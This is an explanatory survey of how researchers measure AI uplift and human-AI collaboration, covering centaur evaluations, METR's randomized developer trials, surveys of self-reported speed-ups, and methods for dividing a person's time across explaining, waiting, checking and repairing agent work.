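If solo scores predict so little about joint work, benchmarks could test people and AI together from the start. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call such tests centaur evaluations in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, designers of these tests must specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

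The score depends on the resources that go into it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow a formula from economics:

Y = f(K, L)

In the formula Y = f(K, L), Y is how well the team does, K is the computing budget and L is the person's time in minutes. The person alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone scores f(K, 0) and the pair scores f(K, L). The formula also gives the value of one more minute of the person's time, which can't be worked out from a single score for the pair.

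One argument for evaluating people and AI together is that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so tests that pit an AI against a person encourage systems that replace people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that such tests leave out abilities a colleague needs, such as asking questions, admitting uncertainty and helping the other person learn. This argument is plausible, but companies also have commercial reasons to automate work, so new benchmarks alone might change little.

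Kulveit and colleagues want to keep solo tests. A self-driving car, for instance, has to be safe by itself even though it shares the road with human drivers. They propose cheap solo tests for every new model, tests with simulated users while developers improve how it collaborates, and tests with real participants when it is close to release.

They also sketch a first experiment on real problems reported by users of open-source software. Programmers would work alone, side by side with an AI, or by handing work back and forth with it. The AI would also work alone. The researchers would measure the code, the time taken and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after, to see whether their skills had changed. A pair that solves a problem slightly less well than the AI alone might still be better if the programmer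 learns from the work.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing platforms between research groups and recruiting participants through commercial services, as companies that run clinical trials do. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes dropping the group that works without AI and estimating how long its members would have taken. Fifty tasks that take a person with AI an hour each would then need only 50 paid hours. The post acknowledges that people and AIs are both bad at such estimates, so this saves money but makes the baseline for measuring augmentation less reliable.

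Users' skill is harder to deal with. A company that tests its model on experienced users will get a better score than a competitor that tests an equally good model on beginners. Random assignment solves this within an experiment but not between experiments. Riedl and Weidmann's results imply that screening participants by how well they do alone wouldn't solve it either, since much of the difference in how well people do with AI is unrelated to how well they do alone. Kulveit and colleagues think a measure of people's skill with AI would be a good place to start. The measure would have to be short, but Riedl and Weidmann warn that three solo questions are too few to rank individuals.

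Results also go out of date quickly. The Oxford trial appeared in a journal about two years after its models were released, when newer ones had replaced them. Researchers can reuse the tasks and the scores of people working alone, which stay valid for longer. But they have to retest people working with the AI for each new model, using participants who haven't seen the questions. People's habits change too, so a gain measured with a new model could be partly due to users having had another year of practice.

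The Stanford project suggests keeping results current through competitions for human-AI teams and experiments inside products, in which companies randomly assign users to different versions. Product experiments cost little and involve people with real goals. But they usually compare one AI with another, so they can show which version serves users better, but not whether users do better with either version than without AI. The Stanford lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, so the proposal has not yet been shown to work in practice.

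### When the person lowers the score

As models improve, a person who checks their answers has less to add. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how much people added on 1,886 items, which included factual questions, long documents and detecting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right, and combining its judgments with people's raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of all items, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers could have reached only 77.8%.

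The possible gain from adding a person shrinks as the AI gets better. In that study, people were right on about 29% of the items that the AI got wrong (8.9 out of 31.1). If an AI were right 95% of the time and people still caught 29% of its errors, they could add at most about 1.4 points. If they also wrongly overruled just 2% of its correct answers, they would lose 1.9 points, which is more than they could gain. People already reject correct AI advice to some extent. Riedl and Weidmann looked at cases in which people gave up a correct answer after using the AI, and with GPT-4o, the AI's advice was correct in most of them.

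These figures come from questions that state exactly what counts as a good answer. In much everyday work, only the user knows that. In Chen and colleagues' tests of underspecified requests, GPT-5.5 scored 29 points higher when it could question the user than when the user revealed nothing. Even when it could ask questions, it scored 36 points lower than when it had all the user's knowledge from the start, partly because the scoring was stricter when it had to ask.

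Which of those two baselines counts as "the AI alone" depends on what could happen in practice. If an employer already has a complete written specification, the score with full knowledge is the right baseline, and the user may well be lowering performance. If the specification exists only in someone's head, the agent can't reach that score without the person. Similarly, patients in the medical trial can't get the 94.9% by leaving the model to work alone, because it has no other way to learn their symptoms. They could get closer to that figure with a model that asked better questions.

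An agent that needs a user's knowledge doesn't necessarily need the user for the whole task. Suppose an agent scores 15 when given only a one-line request and 80 after the user spends five minutes answering its questions. If the user stays for the rest of the hour and rewrites parts that were already right, the score falls to 75. Comparing only the one-line request with the hour-long session would show that involving the user added 60 points, but not that the user should have left after five minutes.

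## Experiments that measure how much AI speeds people up

People who already do a job well may gain little in quality from AI but could still finish sooner. Uplift is the change in a person's speed or quality of work from using an AI system, against a stated comparison. To measure uplift in speed, researchers compare different tasks or different people, and randomly choose which of them get the AI. Ideally they would time the same person doing the same task with AI and then without it, but by the second attempt the person knows the solution.

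### A coin flip for each task

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

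The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do on their projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. If they could, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers submitted the finished code for the project's usual review and reported how long they had worked, including on changes the reviewer asked for.

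Defining the tasks before random assignment prevents the common error of mistaking more output for more work done. Earlier field experiments counted output, such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code for the same purpose.

In the raw data, the 136 tasks with AI took 34% longer than the 110 without. But the coin flips had happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in outline is

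log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI is allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI).

The number b measures the difference in time between tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast, and e^b − 1 converts it to a percentage. Suppose tasks take 130 minutes on average with AI and 100 without it, but the developers had forecast that the first group would take 10% longer even without AI. A simple correction compares 130 with 110, which gives an increase of about 18%.

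After the correction, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Hardly anyone had expected this. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result were:

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
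| Measured | 119 (102 to 139) |

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Their mistake was specific to how AI affected their speed, and weeks of using it hardly changed their minds. Experience may teach people little about this effect because they do each task either with AI or without it, and so can't compare the two times.

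### Capable agents and slower developers

Tests of AI working alone from the same year gave more favourable results. The time horizon of o3, about 110 minutes, was close to the two-hour average of the tasks in the trial. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of the required change correctly on several of the same projects, but the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such a change could pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code works, but the developer would still have to finish it.

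The two results conflict less than they seem to, because horizons are measured by how long tasks take outsiders. If these developers were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders, as METR's own maintainers were, a task at a 110-minute horizon would take them only 6 to 22 minutes.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. The best-supported explanation is that the developers knew their code well. AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had often done before and on those they could do from memory. A developer who was new to one feature of the version-control software thought AI had saved three hours on it. These comparisons use tasks from the same trial, but each group of tasks is small.

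The evidence that large codebases slowed developers down is more indirect. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers described the AI editing unrelated parts of a file or introducing as many errors as it fixed. They also said it lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as which odd line has to stay so that older software keeps working. In an earlier experiment with a much simpler task, building a basic web server from scratch, people with AI were 56% faster. But those programmers were also less experienced with the code, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

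High standards are a plausible cause of the slowdown, but the trial could hardly test this because all the projects were demanding. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. After submitting their work, they spent about as long on reviewers' requests whether or not they had used AI, probably because they had already brought the AI's code up to standard.

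The time spent checking and waiting for the AI's output doesn't fully explain the slowdown. In screen recordings, participants spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up the output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, that comes to about 15 minutes, which is less than the 19 extra minutes even if AI saved no time on anything else.

Becker and colleagues count over-optimism about AI as another cause of the slowdown, because developers could have stopped using AI whenever it held them up. Over-optimism explains why the developers kept using AI, but not why they worked more slowly with it. An unfamiliar editor probably isn't the reason, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were also slower with AI. It's less clear whether the developers did more work with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast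 hour with it, which could mean more thorough work or just wordier code.

The trial is good evidence that AI's strong performance on its own didn't guarantee that it would save these experts time in early 2025. It provides little evidence about beginners, new projects or current agents. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to speed up the same kind of developer.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

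METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February. The trial used the same coin flip for each task, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Negative numbers mean that people took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
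|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But METR (2026) thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by then and that these figures understate the gain. Its main reason is that the trial was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain.

Agents such as Claude Code had become popular, and more developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

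An invented example shows what this does to the estimate. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves a little time on six of them and a lot on the other four:

| Tasks | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 600 | 570 | −5% |
| Four tasks well suited to AI | 400 | 160 | −60% |
| All ten | 1,000 | 730 | −27% |

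If the developer submits only the six ordinary tasks, the trial will tend to measure a saving of 5%, although AI would save 27% on the whole list. The coin flip still works, but it can only divide the tasks that the developer submits. Recruiting more developers who hold back the same kind of task would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

Selection continued after random assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the no-AI tasks that turn out to be slowest, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. METR notes that most developers and tasks seem unaffected, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are the most active users of AI, whose experience may matter most for forecasting.

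Agents also made time harder to record. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks at nine o'clock, moves between them, and has all three results by ten. If the developer reports an hour for each task, the total is three hours for one hour of work, so working with AI appears to take three times as long as it did. Reporting only the minutes spent typing instructions would leave out the time spent checking results and switching between tasks. METR regards this problem as less serious overall than the missing tasks, but it is worst for the developers who rely most on agents.

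The change from +19% to −18% among the returning developers can't be used to measure how much AI improved. Only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, at a third of the original pay, and they may have chosen different tasks. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### One task, two models

A later METR pilot avoided several of these problems by giving everyone the same task and access to AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud (30 November 2026), describes the design. Participants tried to make a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

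Each participant had eight hours of active human time, which counts only time spent attending to the task. If a participant leaves an agent running through lunch, the lunch break doesn't count toward the eight hours.

To turn the results into a speed-up, METR took the level that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours and looked up when people with Fable 5 reached it. They got there after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them

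8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Fixing the level of performance and comparing the times matters because the two groups don't stop at the same result. If METR had compared only the final scripts, it would have found how much better one group's was, but not how much time the better model saved.

Because everyone in the pilot works with an AI, it doesn't need to recruit people who are willing to work without one. Participants also can't hold back the tasks best suited to AI, because they don't choose the task. But the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Its result is compatible with Opus 4.6 making people twice as fast as they would be without AI and Fable 5 making them 3.6 times as fast. It is also compatible with Opus 4.6 slowing people to 0.8 of their normal speed and Fable 5 making them only about 1.4 times as fast.

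The 1.8-fold figure also comes from a single task that may suit agents unusually well. A program can time a script within minutes, so an agent can try many changes and keep the best. Even on this task, the ratio could differ for another target, such as the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after four hours. The ratio does not measure how much the participants contributed, since a stronger model might have made most of the additional progress without them. METR presents the work as a pilot and says that notes like this one get less review than its full research posts.

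Slight evidence suggests that switching to a better model may bring much smaller gains in ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about an accidental experiment. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order shut down Fable 5, and developers who had been using it mostly went back to Opus 4.8 until 1 July. The rate at which projects accepted (merged) their work barely changed. Adopting a coding agent in the first place had raised that rate by far more.

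This doesn't contradict the pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers gave up less by switching. Projects also accept work only after someone reviews it, and review doesn't necessarily speed up when the author works faster. Nobody assigned the developers to a model at random, but the order at least affected them all at once, whatever they were working on.

### Randomizing people instead of tasks

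Researchers can also randomly assign access to AI for months at a time. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that began in March with social scientists who weren't yet using coding agents. The researchers gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to the company's Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over the next six months.

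Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is short for a social-science paper, so finished work might follow later, or the extra time might have gone into projects that nobody will complete. A trial that assigns tasks at random would miss this change, because participants list their tasks beforehand and the researchers measure only how long those tasks take.

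The two groups differed less in their use of AI than the labels "Claude Code" and "no Claude Code" suggest. Of those given free access, 34% used AI to clean data and 42% used it for analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering someone an agent, which is smaller than the effect of using one if many people ignore the offer or find their own AI. That is the right estimate for a university deciding whether to buy subscriptions, but not for a researcher who wants to know what to expect from using the agent every day.

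Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents on their own. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and a language model rated their work higher. Productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so without the randomized groups, readers could easily mistake this difference for a large effect of AI.

Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, set the tasks and the time limit, and measure quality instead of speed. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants 90-minute data-science tasks outside their usual skills. Some could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, and the others had training in public resources such as Stack Overflow. On a scale set by professional data scientists, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and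 17 in prediction.

Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the other, so the uplift did not last once they lost access. This would be hard to detect in a trial where each person switches between AI and no AI, because anything people learned from the AI would also help them on the tasks without it.

Wiles and colleagues started with 986 consultants but measured the work of only the 487 who submitted some. Losing half the participants can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, for instance if people who were struggling gave up more often in one group.

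### Asking people how much they gain

Surveys avoid the difficulty of assigning people to work with or without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

Comparing this with the trials requires converting their percentages into speeds. If AI changes the time a task takes by S, people work 1/(1 + S) times as fast. A change of −18% therefore means they work 1.22 times as fast, and +19% means 0.84 times as fast. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, a far larger reduction than either of METR's trials measured.

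The respondents weren't necessarily wrong, because they were thinking of the work they do now, much of which they might never have done without AI. METR therefore also asked how much more value they produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording. Suppose an analyst used to spend eight hours on a report. With AI, the report takes four hours, and the analyst spends the other four building a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 28 hours without AI, so the analyst is 3.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as one hour's work on the report used to be, the analyst now produces nine hours' worth of value in a day instead of eight, or about 13% more.

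Nobody can check the gains people report against what would have happened without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined, possibly because they knew that people's estimates in the 2025 trial were about 40 percentage points too favourable, though they might have overcorrected. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and judged that both had overstated the value. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply.

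In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR criticised the wording of a survey in which 16 Anthropic employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought this nearly impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45%.

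### Choosing among the designs

A team planning a study has to decide which of these errors it can best live with.

| Design | Can establish | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People's own tasks, assigned at random | Time saved on real work that people agree to submit | Gains on the work and people that stay out |
| One fixed task, people assigned at random | Which tool gets people further on the same work | Whether the gain carries over to other tasks |
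| People assigned at random, doing their own work | The effect of access over months, including on what people take on | How much faster a given task becomes |
| Survey | What people believe they gain, across many kinds of work | Whether they are right |

Assigning each task to be done with or without AI gives the most precise estimate for a small group, because each developer works both ways. Assigning people instead requires more participants, because differences in skill between the groups add noise. METR considered assigning developers to groups but expected this to make recruitment even harder, since some people would have to give up AI for the whole study.

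Better AI also makes every no-AI comparison more expensive. At $50 an hour, a job that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would cost METR $100 with AI and $1,000 without. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which should reduce the number of refusals but can't include long projects. It is also looking for evidence in work already done. One analysis used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions to estimate an upper limit on the gain.

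Researchers could reduce the cost by measuring the gain over no AI once, then comparing each later model with an earlier one. If people with model A were 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, and people with model B were 1.8 times as fast as people with A, then people with B would be 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. This holds only if both studies use the same task, the same target and similar people. Errors also multiply, so if each figure could be 20% too high, the product could be 44% too high, and a third figure with the same possible error would raise that to 73%.

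## Finding where the person's time goes

A controlled trial can show that people finish a task in half the time with AI, but not how they spend that time. They might be writing instructions, waiting for the agent or correcting its work, and each would call for a different improvement. To find out, researchers have to divide the session into parts and time each one.

### Five uses of time

A person working with an agent explains the task, waits while the agent works, answers its questions, checks the result and repairs what is wrong. Suppose a task that would take 10 hours without AI takes four hours with it, a 2.5-fold gain:

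| Step | Hours | What a log records | What a log misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 0.5 | When the user sends each message | Planning before the message |
| Waiting | 1 | How long the agent runs | Whether the user watches or does something else |
| Answering questions | 0.5 | The gap between question and reply | Whether the user is thinking or away |
| Checking | 1.5 | Tests the user runs, comments on the work | Reading |
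| Repairing | 0.5 | New instructions, changes to the files | Work after the session ends |

Screen recordings fill some of these gaps, because they show which file is open and when the user switches to email. But somebody has to label hours of video, so researchers usually record only part of the work. Diaries can cover planning away from the screen, but they depend on memory, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

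The time measured from the same log depends on the counting rule. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, leaves out of its time count any period of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent does anything. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the user typed a message.

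Suppose a user sends a request at 10:00, the agent finishes at 10:03, and the user reads the changes until 10:25 before replying. The first rule counts three minutes. The second counts the ten-minute windows starting at 10:00 and 10:20, for a total of 20 minutes. The user spent 22 minutes reading, or 25 minutes in total if they also watched the agent work.

### The limit set by the human steps

If the agent in the 10-hour example became so fast that the user never had to wait, the task would still take three hours, so the gain would rise only from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold. In general, let T be the time the task takes without AI, W the time spent waiting and H the time the person spends on the other four steps. Then

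speed-up = T / (H + W).

As W shrinks to zero, the speed-up approaches T/H but can't exceed it. The limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3-fold, if the human steps take 30% of the original time, and tenfold if they take 10%. The same reasoning is known in computer science as Amdahl's law, where the part of a program that can't be made faster limits how much faster the whole program can run.

An interaction bottleneck is a step that limits the speed or quality of the joint work because it needs the person. Checking is the largest one in the example. Halving the checking time would cut the total to 3.25 hours (a 3.1-fold gain), while doubling the agent's speed would cut it only to 3.5 hours (2.9-fold).

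The limit holds only while H stays the same. The person has less to repair when the agent is more accurate, but more to read when it produces more. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At the midpoints of those ranges, an agent writes 1,000 lines in about six minutes, and a person takes about 33 minutes to read them.

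Waiting also matters less if the person does other work in the meantime. The task in the example then still takes four hours from start to finish, but only three hours of the person's active time. A study should report both, because a customer with a deadline cares about the elapsed time and an employer paying by the hour cares about the active time.

### From time horizons to speed-up

This formula doesn't include the agent's time horizon. Two agents with the same horizon could need very different amounts of explaining and checking, so the user would gain more from one than from the other.

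This is why Thomas Kwa, in METR's note on the limits of time horizons, says that estimating speed-up from time horizons requires a breakdown of how the person spends their time. The breakdown has to cover tasks of different lengths and agents with different horizons, because it varies with both. With an agent that has an eight-hour horizon, the person might only need to check its work quickly after a one-hour task but spend a lot of time rescuing it on a 20-hour one. Kwa suggests using Cursor logs or screen recordings to get this data.

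Kwa warns that half as many interventions may not mean half the labour. One reason is that the first failures to disappear may be the quick ones to fix. Suppose a user steps in eight times during a project, to fix six slips that take five minutes each and two deep errors that take 45 minutes each, for a total of 120 minutes. If a better agent avoids four of the slips, the number of interventions halves, but the user still spends 100 minutes on them, only a sixth less than before.

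The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. If the better agent builds more on top of a mistake before anyone notices, and each deep error now takes an hour to fix, the total is 130 minutes. The user then steps in half as often but spends more time fixing errors.

The number of interventions alone doesn't show how much time a person spends on them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among the company's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is clearly progress, but if each intervention had come to take 64% longer, the staff would have spent as much time per session on interventions as before.

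### Subtracting the effort from the result

Designers of telephone services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Danieli and Gerbino compared two automated agents that gave out train times. One asked the caller to confirm each detail, while the other included the confirmation in its next question. The first agent succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino couldn't tell whether the difference in success or in length mattered more.

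Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to decide in *PARADISE* (1997). They subtract the costs of a conversation from its success:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures success, each cᵢ is a quantity to keep low, such as the number of messages or corrections, and α and the wᵢ are weights. N puts κ and each cᵢ on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

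The success measure, κ, corrects for lucky guesses. If the agent and caller get a share A of the details right, and chance alone would produce a share E, then κ = (A − E)/(1 − E). An agent that gets 79.5% right when chance would give 7.9% has a κ of about 0.78, and one that does no better than chance has a κ of 0.

The weights come from the users, who rate their satisfaction after each conversation. A regression then finds which measures best predict those ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for eight callers per agent:

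| | Confirms separately | Confirms in passing |
|---|---|---|
| Success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent on corrections | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

In this example, success has a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78. Total utterances are left out because they rise and fall almost exactly with corrections. The agent that confirms separately gains about 0.10 for its higher success but loses 0.54 for its corrections, so it scores lower overall.

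Once researchers know the weights, they can score new conversations without asking anyone to rate them. But Walker and colleagues warn that weights from one task may not suit another. Satisfaction is also a questionable guide for agents that act out of the user's sight. In tests with people playing τ-bench's customers, satisfaction was only weakly related to whether the agent had changed the right records, so weights fitted to those ratings could favour an agent that is pleasant but fails the task.

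Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, subtract effort too, but let the price vary. Every question an agent asks costs one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A language model judges both. The overall score is

result − λ × attention cost,

where λ is how much of the result a user would give up to save one unit. If λ is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a perfectly clear question about something the agent could have looked up costs two units, or six points out of 100. A busier user can choose a higher λ. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with the formula about which took more effort in 75% of cases, leaving out ties. That supports the extra charges, though it doesn't turn the units into minutes.

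### Usefulness at each level of involvement

Both formulas give one score per conversation, so they don't show what the user would get by staying longer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, instead plot the usefulness of the joint work against the user's effort. They call this collaborative effort scaling.

Two invented agents show why the curve matters:

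| Rounds with the user | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 64 | 53 |
| 3 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 66 | 78 |
| 8 | 66 | 82 |

P produces a good first draft but hardly improves it, while Q starts badly but makes good use of comments and catches up with P at the third round. P is the better choice for someone who wants a quick answer, and Q for someone who has an afternoon to work with it. But P would score higher on a benchmark that stops after one round, which would lead both people to choose P.

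Shen and colleagues take three numbers from each curve. Overall utility is the best score the work reaches. Refinement gain is that score minus the first draft's score. Usability drop is how much lower the score would be if the user gave up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress.

They tested four models on the travel-planning task in Collaborative Gym, with GPT-4o playing the user. A basic agent worked with the user directly, and a second version first decided whether it should collaborate at that point. The scores run from 0 to 1:

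| Model | Alone | Basic, best plan | Basic, last plan | Second version, best plan | Second version, last plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.450 | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.479 | 0.544 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.534 | 0.496 | 0.539 | 0.498 |

The best joint plan beat the agent working alone in six of the eight combinations, and the last joint plan did so in five. Scoring the best plan can overstate the benefit of working together, because a user would have to recognise that plan and stop there. With the second version of GPT-4o, the best joint plan scored higher than the agent's solo plan, but the last one scored lower. Refinement gain can also overstate the benefit, because it is never negative, even when the work ends up worse than the first draft.

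For all the agents, scores levelled off after about five rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4, the basic version and the version with the extra step reached almost the same best score, but an impatient user who gave up early would have lost 0.23 with the extra step and 0.14 without it. The extra step therefore made the agent less suitable for people who want to see progress soon.

The experiment in *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*, a July 2026 conference paper by Shen and colleagues, measures effort by counting rounds, so a one-word approval counts as much as a page of criticism. The paper also compares how much text the simulated user wrote, and finds that GPT-4o and Llama often needed more text from the user without producing better plans. These models are old, the user was a program and travel planning was the only task, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than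 for judging current agents.

### Records of real use

Records of ordinary work can show where people actually step in. SWE-chat's September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, whose developers installed a tool that saves their conversations with coding agents. Anthropic's autonomy study covers far more sessions, but only of Claude Code and only from late 2025 to early 2026. For Claude Code, the two give similar pictures of how long the agent runs:

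| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of turns | Over 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 in late September | Over 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent stops to ask | More than the user interrupts | About 3% |

The short median means most waits are brief. A person who sits through 180 turns of 20 seconds has waited an hour but could hardly have used that hour for anything else. During the rare turns that last most of an hour, the person can leave and do other work.

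By their 750th session, users approved all the agent's actions in advance in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving every step and instead watched for trouble. This probably changes when they spend time on supervision, but we can't tell from these counts whether they spend less.

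The studies disagree about whether Claude Code asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, especially on complex tasks, where it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupt more often. They studied different users, and they may also count questions differently, since in their example of a stop, the agent used a special tool for asking.

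An interruption isn't always a sign of bad work, either. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted 32% of the time to supply missing context or a correction, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to go on alone. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and 12% of the time it stopped to ask for passwords or other access. A more capable model might choose an approach itself but would still need the access.

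Complaints after a turn are much more common than interruptions. In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages. A small language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was a complaint in only 79% of test cases, so the true rate could be quite different. The rate also counts a quick remark the same as an hour of debugging, as SWE-Together's correction score does.

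What happened to the code is further evidence of checking and repairing. Only 59% of the lines agents wrote reached the saved version of the project, and users deleted about 30%. Sessions in which the user and the agent both wrote code took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 saved lines, compared with 10.7 when the agent wrote nearly everything. This difference doesn't show that sharing the work makes it faster, because users chose how to work on each task and the times exclude any coding they did before or after the session.

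SWE-chat also misses many failures, because a session enters the collection only if the developer saves some work from it. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. If users had also abandoned one unrecorded session for every four recorded, and each abandoned session scored zero, the average would be 59.

### Estimating the time without AI

In the 10-hour example, logs can provide an estimate of the four hours the task took with AI, but not of the 10 hours it would have taken without AI. Nobody did the task without AI, so the 10 hours is a guess. If the task would really have taken six hours, the gain was only 1.5-fold.

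METR made such a guess from the Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded, leaving out failed attempts, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff spent, counted in ten-minute windows, and found time savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person.

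METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by staff, and usually too high. It estimated the time a general engineer would need, but the staff mostly did work they specialised in and would have finished sooner. It also tended to count a session as successful when the user left without complaining.

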